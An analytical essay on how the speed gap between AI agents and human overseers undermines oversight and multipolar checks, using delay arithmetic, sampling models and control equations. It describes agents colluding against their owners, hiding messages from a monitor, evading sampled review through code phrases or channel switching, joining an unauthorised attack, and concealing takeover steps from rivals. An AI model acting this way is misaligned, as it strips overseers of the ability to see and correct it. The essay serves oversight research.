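# How the Speed Gap Between AI Agents and Human Overseers Affects Stability Among Many AI Systems

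## Many AI systems, their human overseers and the time between them

The speed gap between AI agents and human overseers is the time an overseer needs for one full response to something the agents have done, divided by the time the agents need for one exchange with each other. If the response takes a day and the exchange takes a second, the speed gap is 86,400. The ratio matters because some people hope that, in a future with several powerful AI systems instead of one, the systems would hold each other in check and humans could correct whatever still went wrong. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for such a future partly on the ground that rule by a single power has historically tended towards totalitarianism, while plural institutions have proved more resilient. The question is whether these checks and corrections would still work when the agents observe, communicate and act far faster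 than the people responsible for them can follow.

### Agents and overseers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting, observing the result and acting again. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, treats the repeated loop of planning, acting with the available tools and observing as the defining feature of an agent. The model does the planning. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as running a command or placing an order, and feeds the outcome back to the model as new input. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent has to wait for a person. Otherwise, the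 loop runs as fast as the computers allow.

Agents can affect one another through any channel they share, including formatted requests, messages in plain English and shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and a second created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it while people kept telling them that it did not exist. Developers are also building common standards for these channels. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite two, Agent2Agent for messages between agents and the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools, as signs of a coming economy in which agents trade with each other.

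That economy is still limited. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business. The main exception was coding, where one agent divides a job among several others. Agents with different owners still interact, for instance when a customer uses a personal agent to deal with a firm's automated service desk.

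An overseer is a person or institution that is responsible for watching AI agents and can correct or stop them, such as a manager, a company, a regulator or a state. An overseer's control depends on who owns the agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can inspect and halt any of them. Where several organisations share a platform, each can halt only its own agents, and on the open internet there may be nobody with authority over both sides of an exchange. Regulators and states oversee agents less directly, by writing rules and punishing breaches, though a state may also run agents itself.

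Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's actions. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow this kind of oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) classifies oversight by when it happens (after the action, during it, or as continuous monitoring of the whole system) and concludes that irreversible actions need intervention in real time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that this is practical when agents run at superhuman speed and interact with one another, and warns that kill switches and rollbacks may fail too. If so, the law may leave a person as what *AI Agents Under EU Law*, borrowing the legal scholar Fink's term, calls a "liability sponge", formally in charge of events they had no chance to prevent.

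### How a speed gap arises

In a hypothetical case, a bicycle maker and a wheelchair maker buy aluminium tubing on the same online exchange, and each uses an AI purchasing agent. Either agent can see the other's bid and answer it in 30 seconds. A manager at the bicycle firm reads a purchasing report at nine every morning.

Suppose that trouble starts just after nine on Monday. The manager learns of it at nine on Tuesday, then needs perhaps an hour to work out what happened, choose a remedy and change the agent's instructions. The oversight delay is the time from an event to an effective human response, including noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. Here it is 25 hours, nearly all of which passes before the manager notices the trouble. In that time the agents can complete 3,000 exchanges of 30 seconds each, so the speed gap is 3,000.

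A daily report suits a purchasing department in which human buyers make a few bids a day. The gap opened because the firm replaced those buyers with AI agents and still reported only once a day, not because anyone was careless.

Hiring more managers would increase throughput, which is how much can be reviewed per hour, but it would not shorten the delay. The agents get through 2,880 exchanges a day, and at a minute each a reader would need 48 hours to review them. Six readers could do it in one working day, but all six would still open the log on Tuesday morning. Limited throughput and delay also make each other worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests from an agent stop paying attention to what they approve. An overseer in that state may respond within seconds without noticing any problems.

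### Two opposite failures

Suppose the two purchasing agents are both told to secure next month's tubing and to go 5 per cent higher if the other firm bids. They answer each other every 30 seconds, so the price doubles about every seven minutes and after fifty minutes is more than 130 times its starting level. This is a runaway interaction, a chain of automated responses that amplify one another although no participant intends the outcome. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a set limit is crossed, would end it early. Here, that could be a spending limit. Without one, a person has to step in before the point of no return, after which a response can no longer undo or punish what was done. If the exchange lets buyers cancel until six in the evening, that point is six o'clock, and the manager opens the report fifteen hours later.

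In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). The incident did no harm. The cause was a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input and either dampens or amplifies what the system does next. Hammond and colleagues expect more amplifying loops as fast agents spread, because competition pushes firms to use agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them.

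The opposite problem can arise if each firm instead grades its agent on the share of purchases it closes below list price. The agents could then sell the same pallet of tubing back and forth all day at a penny under list. Each sale would count as a success but cost the firms a handling fee. This is collusion, meaning cooperation among agents that serves them or their task at the expense of those they should answer to. Agents should answer first to their owners, but also to the public where the law forbids a practice that the owners might welcome.

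German petrol stations are a real case of the second sort. Many adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues summarise, adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, at drivers' expense. The researchers inferred collusion from the prices and did not need evidence that the programs had exchanged messages. Software this simple can hardly be said to intend to collude, but a learning system can arrive at high prices because they prove profitable.

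Shortening the reporting delay is a more complete answer to runaway interaction than to collusion, because catching collusion also requires someone to know what to look for. The report on a runaway interaction would alarm the manager, and its only problem is that it arrives too late. The report on a day of collusion looks excellent. No single trade crosses a limit, so the circuit breaker that would have stopped the bidding war never trips, and a faster report would only show the manager the same good figures earlier.

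### Three tests of stability

A "multipolar" world is one in which several AI systems or their owners hold power and none can dominate the rest, as opposed to a "unipolar" one. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, which traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the term for any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. *The Polarity Problem* distinguishes the two by whether one artificial superintelligence or several will shape the future. Because the first definition includes owners, it also covers companies and states that hold power through their AI, and so applies to much of the present world.

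A multipolar world can still be terrible or be on its way to becoming unipolar, so multipolar stability requires passing three further tests. The takeover test is whether every system and coalition of systems is unable to take control. The rivalry test is whether competition among them avoids disaster. The correction test is whether humans keep the power to correct the systems as a whole.

Collusion bears most directly on the takeover test, since a group of agents may be able to do together what none could do alone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) allows that several very capable AI systems might either combine against humans or compete among themselves. It adds that a human strategy of playing them off against each other is hard to formalise. Runaway interaction bears mainly on the rivalry test. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva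 of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describe a hypothetical case in which two states deploy agents for cyber attack and cyber defence. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks get it further into the network, and the defending agent learns that striking back protects better than waiting. Without human control over escalation, the exchange could grow into attacks with physical consequences.

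Either the rivalry test or the correction test can fail without the other. The easier case is when only the rivalry test fails. For example, runaway rivalry among agents might do serious damage in an hour, after which people switch the agents off, compensate the losers and rewrite the rules. The correction test is still met because human authority is intact. If the damage had been irreversible, the correction test would have failed too.

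The other direction is more troubling because nothing dramatic need happen. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies automate their management because those that hold back lose ground. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other. As their deals get faster, human-run banks become too slow for them, so they switch to their own digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against anyone. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human interests, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. Humans lose their place in the system and eventually die out, even though no company ever dominates the others and no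 war breaks out among them.

Critch's story is fiction, so it can show only that the outcome is coherent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism. Economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over the labour and thought, the second reason disappears, and this can happen without any coordinated grab for power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a related formal argument that leverage belongs to whoever controls what the AI cannot get elsewhere, so people should track how much AI still depends on them for things like chips and electricity, as well as how capable it is.

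Speed plays a limited part in this second kind of failure. Kulveit and colleagues do cite it, expecting AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee closely. Critch, however, holds that the underlying competitive pressure to produce can exclude humans regardless of how fast the agents are. If so, closing the speed gap would help meet the correction test but would not guarantee that it is met.

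Some proposals for governing AI already treat the two conditions separately. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) would judge stability by whether power stays distributed and each actor can check the others. It also calls for institutions that can revoke powers already granted. A companion to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists multi-agent stability and human oversight as separate principles among its ten, and describes practice for multi-agent systems as still being researched.

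### What there is to go on

Nobody has yet observed a world of powerful, fast and independent AI systems, so the evidence has to come from related fields. Financial markets have the longest record of machines outpacing their human overseers, and exchanges time-stamp every trade. But trading algorithms are far simpler than these AI systems, as Tomašev and colleagues concede, so a market crash is better evidence about feedback than about how systems that plan and negotiate would behave.

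Cyber operations add real opponents who adapt to each other. But victims and attackers both keep much of what happened secret, so the public cases may not be typical.

Game theorists can isolate the effect of time by varying the reaction lag (the time a player needs to see another's move and respond) while holding everything else in the model fixed. This is impossible in a real market or network. But the conclusions depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. Hammond and colleagues also note that most work on unstable dynamics has used small, abstract games with simple learning programs.

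The largest well-documented case involving actual AI agents dates from July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence, but it is one incident among one developer's agents during a test, and the three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study it.

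## Why many AI systems might check one another, and what this assumes about time

The hope that several powerful AI systems will be safer than one depends on what happens if one of them tries to gain power over the rest. Humans will come through safely only if five conditions all hold, and each depends on how fast one thing happens relative to another.

| Premise | Speeds that matter |
|---|---|
| No system or coalition can already overpower the rest | How fast each system gains resources and ability |
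| The others notice the attempt | How soon a rival detects it, against how long it stays hidden |
| The others have reason to resist | How many offers AI systems can exchange before a human can make one |
| The others can resist in time | How long resistance takes, against how long remains before the point of no return |
| Their resistance also protects humans | How soon humans can respond to what the AI systems do to each other |

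Only the premise about resisting in time explicitly concerns speed. People usually discuss the other premises in terms of power and motive, so it is easy to miss how much they also assume about time.

### The case for rivals as guards

James Madison gave the classic version of the argument in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), written in defense of the proposed American constitution. He wrote that the great security against one branch of government absorbing the others was to give the officials of each branch "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives to resist encroachments". This works even if nobody is virtuous, because a senator who merely wants to keep a senator's powers will obstruct a president who tries to take them.

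Madison feared a "gradual concentration" of power, and people staffed every branch, so all the branches read, argued and voted at about the same pace. The constitution also makes Congress wait for the president, who has ten days to veto a bill, which has no force in the meantime. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government and rivalry between the branches an auxiliary precaution, so he didn't expect rivalry to protect the public by itself.

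An obvious worry about applying this to AI is that the systems would collude. Eric Drexler (2019) responded in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, by describing what makes collusion easy or hard. A few similar actors can collude easily if they communicate freely, can see what the others did and deal with each other repeatedly, especially if the plan can succeed without all of them. Collusion is hard in a large and varied group whose members have few ways to communicate, act once without seeing the results, and need everyone else to cooperate.

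*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints the argument with comments from 2025, describes an organisation that would keep it hard for AI systems to collude. Some systems draft plans, and others compete to find fault with them. Humans choose among the plans with AI advice, specialised agents carry out parts of the chosen plan, and other systems monitor the work. Any one critic might expose a deceptive plan. Each system gets only the information its job requires and starts each problem with no memory of the last.

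This argument shows that a designer who controls the whole arrangement could make collusion difficult, which is a narrower claim than safety through plurality. Nobody has that control when agents from different companies meet on the open internet, and those agents can keep memories, send each other messages and deal with each other many times. Speed particularly strengthens one condition on Drexler's list, repeated dealings, which let colluders test each other. Agents that complete one exchange per second have as many in an hour as two people meeting weekly have in 69 years.

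It is also unclear how well designers can control what passes between the systems. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text for a second model to decode, while an equally capable model watched for secret messages. GPT-4 got messages through undetected 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while the older GPT-2 could not do it at all. Success rates rose when the sender and recipient shared background knowledge that the watcher lacked. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the experiment tested their ability to do it, not their inclination. These models are several generations old, and the newer ones among them did better.

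Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and forecasting of AI, takes a more relaxed view, which doesn't depend on anyone preventing collusion. Barnett expects AI systems to get better at coordinating gradually, and expects people to hand over control of the world when the systems are only modestly better at it than humans. Flawless coordination may come later, but by then humans will no longer be in charge of dealing with it. Before then, power would concentrate slowly enough for people to notice and pull back. Barnett adds that agents with unequal power and separate aims tend to settle into law and trade, because even the strong usually lose less by working within the law than by fighting. A group that coordinates unusually well can operate within a legal system without destroying it.

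Much of this is plausible, since rich and well-organised minorities exist in most countries and rarely stage coups. But "modestly better" could mean more skilled or faster. Suppose that two AI agents are no more skilled than two diplomats, and that either pair needs 200 exchanges to reach an agreement. At two exchanges a day, the diplomats would need more than three months, while the agents, at one exchange per second, would finish in under four minutes. People need calendar time to notice and pull back, so even agents with ordinary diplomatic skill could reach an agreement before people have time to do either.

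People also cannot count on language models to cooperate unaided. Hammond and colleagues report a test in which 15 models had to share a fishery, share a pasture and limit industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

### The case that they would side with each other

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, reaches the opposite conclusion from Drexler. It predicts that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, would ally against humans even if they felt no loyalty to each other. The reason it gives is that the powerful can negotiate with one another more often than the weak can join in.

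In its main illustration, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is decent, and the nation leaves to consider it. Before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its enemy several times on other business. It hints at the offer to gain an advantage in those talks, which makes the enemy suspicious and the trap less valuable. The enemy then makes a better offer. The two nations end up dividing the territory, although neither set out to cheat the tribe.

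The outcome of this story depends mostly on the speed gap. Agents as fast as the two that bid for aluminium tubing could exchange thousands of offers between a human's daily visits. But extra rounds must bring diminishing returns. If a deal takes 50 rounds, a gap of 100 shuts humans out as thoroughly as a gap of a million. A slow party can also leave an offer open, which the tribesman in the story did not do. Any member of a plot can then claim a standing reward for exposing it at any moment, without another meeting. The plotters can still outbid the reward, but they have to keep doing so for every member who might talk.

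The historical analogy is also weaker than it looks. One commenter on the post objected that colonial powers mostly fought and raced each other, and that indigenous peoples took different sides. The commenter argued that, in what is now the United States, the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and that the choice of ally probably mattered. But the commenter did not claim that colonised peoples generally came out ahead. This casts doubt on a different premise, that rivalry among the strong protects the weak, because rivals may have good reason to resist one another, and do so, while the weaker people they fight over still lose.

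Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise at all. Much commercial software handles a request, returns an answer and keeps no memory of the transaction. An AI that reviews a hospital patient's treatment, then assesses a building's safety milliseconds later with no memory of the patient, has little opportunity to conspire. This is a sound reason to build systems this way where possible, but the argument is weaker for agents that work on one task for days and keep notes as they go.

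Very capable systems might collude without communicating, if they reason so similarly that each can predict whether the others will join a conspiracy. Hammond and colleagues use the standard example of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent facing a near-copy of itself may cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Slowing the messages between such agents would not prevent this kind of collusion. The possibility matters more if a handful of models run most of the world's agents, because a market with a million agents may then contain only a few distinct decision-makers.

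Copying also weakens Madison's reasoning. An ambitious politician needs other people, any of whom can refuse to help or report the plan, and recruiting them takes time in which rivals may hear of it. An AI system that can copy itself and share memory among the copies needs no recruits. Its rivals would have to notice the computing power it uses or the copies' actions, and copying may take minutes, while organising a political faction takes months. This advantage is limited because copies that work on different problems accumulate different experiences and could develop conflicting aims, while copies kept in perfect agreement are effectively one system that can be attacked in several places.

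Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that a world with several powers could still come under a single power, through a later technological breakthrough or a binding agreement among them. If several powers remained, cheap copying of digital workers could drive wages down to the cost of running another copy, which may be far below what a person needs to live. Rivals could effectively check every AI system while people without capital became destitute.

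Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which automated companies leave humans with no place in the economy. It undermines the premise that others will notice an attempt to take power, because no one makes such an attempt, and rivals watching each other for signs of a coup would find nothing to report. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that reaches much the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Critch and others for the general point that capable AI agents, each faithful to its own user, can still produce disastrous results together.

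### When the guards and the guarded run at different speeds

Mutual checking is most likely to work if all the AI systems are equally fast and only the humans are slow. If one system then tried to seize a competitor's computers, it would meet resistance within seconds, and every other system would be fast enough to help the competitor. The takeover test could be met without any human action.

Humans would still bear the consequences of these exchanges. Suppose each system misreads a harmless move as an attack once in every 100,000 exchanges. At one exchange a day, that is one false alarm in about 270 years. At one per second, it is nearly one a day, and each could start a round of retaliation that finishes before anyone has read the first alert. Humans would have no time to mediate, so preventing this requires rules that the agents already follow. Owners may even prefer to keep people out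 because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, a threat of automatic retaliation may be credible only if no human can cancel it. The speed that lets AI systems deter one another can therefore leave humans unable to correct them.

If one bloc of AI systems is faster than its rivals, the outcome depends on how much work each side has to do. Say that a takeover needs N steps after its first visible sign, each of which takes the fast bloc a time f. Detecting and blocking it needs R steps, each of which takes the rivals a time s. The rivals succeed if

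R × s < N × f, or equivalently s/f < N/R.

If the takeover needs 1,000 steps and the defence 200, rivals can still stop it if they are less than five times slower than the bloc. At ten times slower, they fail. If each of the bloc's steps takes one second, the takeover is over in about 17 minutes, while the defence needs 33. Mutual checking can therefore work when rivals are somewhat slower, but secrecy quickly reduces how much slower they can be. If the bloc hides its first 900 steps, only 100 remain after the first visible sign, and even rivals of equal speed will be too late.

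A lead in speed can also destroy the balance the argument assumes. If two blocs begin with equal resources, and one doubles them every ten days and the other every twenty, the faster bloc will have eight times as much as the slower one after sixty days. Bostrom made the related point that if AI goes from human-level to far superhuman ability in only days or weeks, two independent projects are unlikely to be making that transition at the same time, so there may never be several comparable systems to check each other.

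Whether unequal speed helps people depends largely on whom the fast bloc answers to. A commenter on the post about AGIs allying against humans suggested that AI systems with some concern for human interests would form a coalition around those interests, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. If that coalition were the faster one, unequal speed would help. But people would be relying on protection they could not replace, so the result of the takeover test would depend on the coalition's continued goodwill.

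The need for physical resources is the best reason to think the agents' speed may matter less than it seems. Agents may plan in seconds, but chips, power stations and factories take months or years to build. If a bid for power needs a new data centre that takes 18 months to build, a human inspector who visits every quarter has six chances to notice it. Barnett's picture of a gradual and visible concentration of power fits these conditions well.

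The protection holds only if the point of no return is a physical step, because money, software and access to existing computers can change hands at digital speed. Agents can also bargain during the 18 months of building. At one exchange per second, they have 47 million chances to buy off the rivals who were supposed to object. Hammond and colleagues caution that in catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden shifts, a mostly slow system with a few fast elements can still change abruptly, though they say it is not always clear how closely such models match real events.

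Construction is slow for defenders too, so a defence that needs new hardware has to be in place before the attack starts. This makes preparation more valuable than quick reactions. Drexler's plan in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* includes this kind of preparation. Some AI systems would search for winning attacks in simulated war games, and others would look for ways to prevent them.

### What experts believe and what researchers have tested

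Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk. One was "multi-agent risks", which includes conflict, collusion and cascading failures, and 109 of the experts counted it within their expertise.

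For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The top level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments continued as they were. With practical and cost-effective precautions, their average estimate of that chance was still at least 5 per cent for every risk, including multi-agent risks.

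These figures are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as measured frequencies. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and earlier research has found that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than skilled general forecasters do. The survey also had no question about whether several AI systems would be safer than one, so an expert could think multi-agent risks serious and still consider a single dominant system worse.

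The written comments are more informative about speed, and they conflict. One expert worried most about large numbers of cooperating agents, which might exploit weaknesses "faster than humans can intervene". Another expected society to become so dependent on its agents that nobody could turn them off to find out what had gone wrong. A third saw multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other dangers and thought transparency and deployment controls could contain them.

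Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report is closer to evidence because it collects experiments and real incidents, but its overall judgement is still expert opinion. It also isn't fully independent of the survey, because Chandler Smith and The Anh Han co-wrote both. Collusion bears directly on whether rivals would resist a bid for power, but Hammond and colleagues found that the great majority of research on it was either speculative or confined to simple settings. They knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had developed goals or abilities of its own that posed an obvious risk. Systems of many advanced agents were still rare in February 2025, so the absence of cases was weak evidence that such groups would be safe.

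## How large the gap is and why late correction fails

The four stages of oversight delay (noticing, understanding, deciding and acting) can differ greatly in length, and speeding up a short one does little to reduce the total delay. If the manager of the bicycle firm had worked twice as fast on Tuesday morning, that would have saved only half an hour out of 25 hours.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists what a human reviewer needs for real control: evidence clear enough to use, time to weigh it, the authority to step in and a way to change what happens. These match the four stages fairly closely. If one is missing, the delay is in effect infinite. A reviewer without authority, for example, can never move from deciding to acting, however early the evidence arrives.

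### How quickly people respond

People are fastest when they know what signal to expect and have only one possible response to it. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for equipment delays. Detecting the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds, and moving the finger took most of the rest. People can therefore notice a signal and act on it in less than a quarter of a second, but only because this task required no understanding or decision.

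Understanding is much slower. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch speakers reading short texts about as difficult as newspaper articles. They averaged 252 words per minute, close to the 240 found in earlier research. An agent's log is harder to read than a newspaper. Mitchell and colleagues list what an overseer may have to follow, including the agent's reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools and their settings, and its exchanges with other components. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, can be unanswerable in practice. Reading speed therefore gives only the minimum time that understanding takes, and long periods of monitoring add to that time by wearing down attention.

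No comparable figure exists for how long people take to decide, because that depends heavily on whether the person who understands the problem is allowed to act alone. An on-call engineer can shut down a server at once, while a regulator may have to hold a hearing first.

The best figures on how long real organisations take to notice a problem come from computer security. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025 the median intruder spent 14 days in a victim's network before anyone detected the intrusion, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. These intruders were hiding, so people should notice agents that work in the open much sooner. But the 14 days cover only noticing, the first of the four stages.

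The attackers got faster over the same period. Often one group breaks in and a second group takes over to do the damage. The median time between the break-in and the takeover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Fourteen days is about 55,000 times as long as 22 seconds. A gap of this size can evidently open without AI agents, since Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused the breaches and traces most of them to ordinary human and organisational failures.

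### How quickly AI agents work

Language models produce text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52, both at their highest effort settings (*GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*). Smaller models and models on special hardware run faster. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at over 280 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times its standard speed.

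| Reader or model | Words per minute | Multiple of human reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult reading silently | 240 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,300 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,400 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12,600 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 34,000 | 140 |

A factor of ten is manageable, since ten people could share the reading. The number of agents matters more. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running at once solved a famous problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. At 240 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need almost 3,400 years to read that output. Reading it as it was produced would have taken about 77,000 people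 working around the clock.

The gap looks smaller when measured by messages. If 10,000 agents had worked throughout, each would have sent about 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes. (This is rough, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem along the way.) At that rate, a supervisor who could respond within an hour would face a speed gap of only about three for trouble that spreads between agents by message. But a supervisor would have had to read more than eight messages a second to keep up with all of them. A large group of agents can send more messages than an overseer can read, even when each agent writes to the others fairly infrequently.

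### When reviewers fall behind

Too little throughput eventually becomes delay. Suppose that items arrive at a rate A and reviewers get through them in order at a lower rate B. By time t, A × t items have arrived, and the reviewers reach the last of them at time A × t / B. That item therefore waits

A × t / B − t = (A/B − 1) × t.

When agents send messages faster than people can review them, the wait for review grows for as long as the agents keep working. In the Navier–Stokes run, messages arrived at about 30,700 an hour. One reviewer working without breaks and spending a minute on each message would take three weeks to reach one sent at the end of the first hour. With 100 reviewers, a message sent at the end of the run would wait 15 days. With 512, there would be no backlog. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among the failures to expect from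 multi-agent systems.

Reviewers could read the newest messages first, which would keep some responses prompt, but they would never get to most of the others. If most messages will go unread anyway, it is better to choose at random which ones to read. Say a problem leaves n traces in the record, and reviewers read a share p of everything. Their chance of seeing at least one trace is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

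If reviewers read 1 per cent of the messages and there are 300 independent traces, they have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. One per cent of 2.7 million messages is 27,000, which five or six people could read in the 88 hours if they worked around the clock. Reading all the messages at the same pace would take 512 people.

Reviewers who read a random 1 per cent of messages have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 traces, but only if they recognise every trace they read and each trace is drawn independently. Single messages often make little sense out of context, so reviewers may prefer to draw whole conversations. If all 300 traces are in one conversation, the chance of drawing it is 1 per cent. If they are spread over ten, the chance of drawing at least one of the ten is still only about 10 per cent. Even when reviewers draw single messages, the chance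 of catching a trace falls from 95 per cent to 26 if they recognise only one in ten, at random. If the agents use a code phrase that no reviewer understands, the failures are no longer independent, and 300 traces are no more likely to be recognised than one. Agents that find out which channel reviewers are sampling could also switch to another.

A random sample is as likely to include a trivial message as a dangerous one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends restricting what agents can do without further authorisation and directing reviewers to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. In effect, reviewers would check every action in a small, important class and sample the rest.

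Sampling also takes time to work. If a problem leaves one trace at the start and the number of new traces doubles every ten minutes, about 80 minutes pass before there are 300 of them. By then the problem is about 250 times its original size.

### How late a correction can come

Whether 80 minutes is too long depends on how fast the problem grows and what the overseer does about it. Let x(t) be the size of a disturbance at time t, for example the amount by which a price differs from its normal level. Left alone, it grows at a rate a. The overseer pushes back with a strength k, in proportion to the size the disturbance had a time d ago, because that is the latest news. The rate at which the disturbance changes is then

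x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − d).

If there is no delay, any k greater than a makes the disturbance die away. As the delay lengthens, there comes a point where the disturbance neither dies away nor grows but swings steadily back and forth, like the wave cos(ωt). Putting this wave into the equation gives two conditions:

a = k·cos(ωd) and ω = k·sin(ωd).

Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by ωd gives

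a·d = ωd / tan(ωd).

At this point ωd is an angle between zero and a right angle, so its tangent is larger than the angle. This means a·d is below 1 where stability ends, whatever k the overseer chooses. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) gives the exact limit for each strength of correction and shows that no strength works once the delay reaches 1/a. Since a disturbance doubles in about 0.69/a, a correction of this kind has to arrive within about 1.44 doubling times.

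In terms of the speed gap, this limit means that if a disturbance doubles every m exchanges between agents, proportional correction can work only if the gap is below 1.44 × m. In the bidding war over aluminium tubing, the price doubled about every 14 exchanges, so the gap had to be below about 20, but it was 3,000. If agents instead exchange messages every second and a disturbance doubles only once a month, weekly meetings are frequent enough, even though the gap is over 600,000.

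Staying under the limit is necessary but not sufficient, because the strength of the correction must also suit the delay. The table applies the formula of Kunisch and Rodrigues to a disturbance that doubles every ten minutes. Strength is the share of the last known disturbance that the overseer removes per minute.

| Delay | Weakest correction that works | Strongest correction that works |
|---|---|---|
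| 1 minute | just over 6.9% | 153% |
| 5 minutes | just over 6.9% | 27% |
| 10 minutes | just over 6.9% | 11.6% |
| 14 minutes | just over 6.9% | 7.2% |
| 15 minutes | none | none |

An overseer with a one-minute delay doesn't need to be precise about how strongly to correct. With a 14-minute delay, the strength of the correction has to be almost exactly right, which in practice means the overseer has already lost control.

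Corrections that are too strong fail because the overseer keeps fixing a problem that has already gone. Suppose a share that normally trades at $100 is trading at $101. Some trading programs buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, so any gap above or below the normal price doubles every ten minutes. A market official who sees prices ten minutes late trades against the gap, each minute pushing the price back by 20 per cent of the gap on the screen.

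The price reaches $102 after ten minutes, when the official starts selling. After 20 minutes it is back at exactly $100, and anyone with current prices would stop selling. But the official's screen still shows $102, so the official keeps selling. The trading programs also sell as the price falls below normal, and after 30 minutes it is $96. The official then sees the fall and buys for too long. The price is almost $107 after 50 minutes and over $110 after an hour, and the swings keep growing. At 9 per cent per minute instead of 20, the gap would peak at a little over $2 and then fade with some oscillation. Real markets can move faster than this, as American shares did in the crash of 2010.

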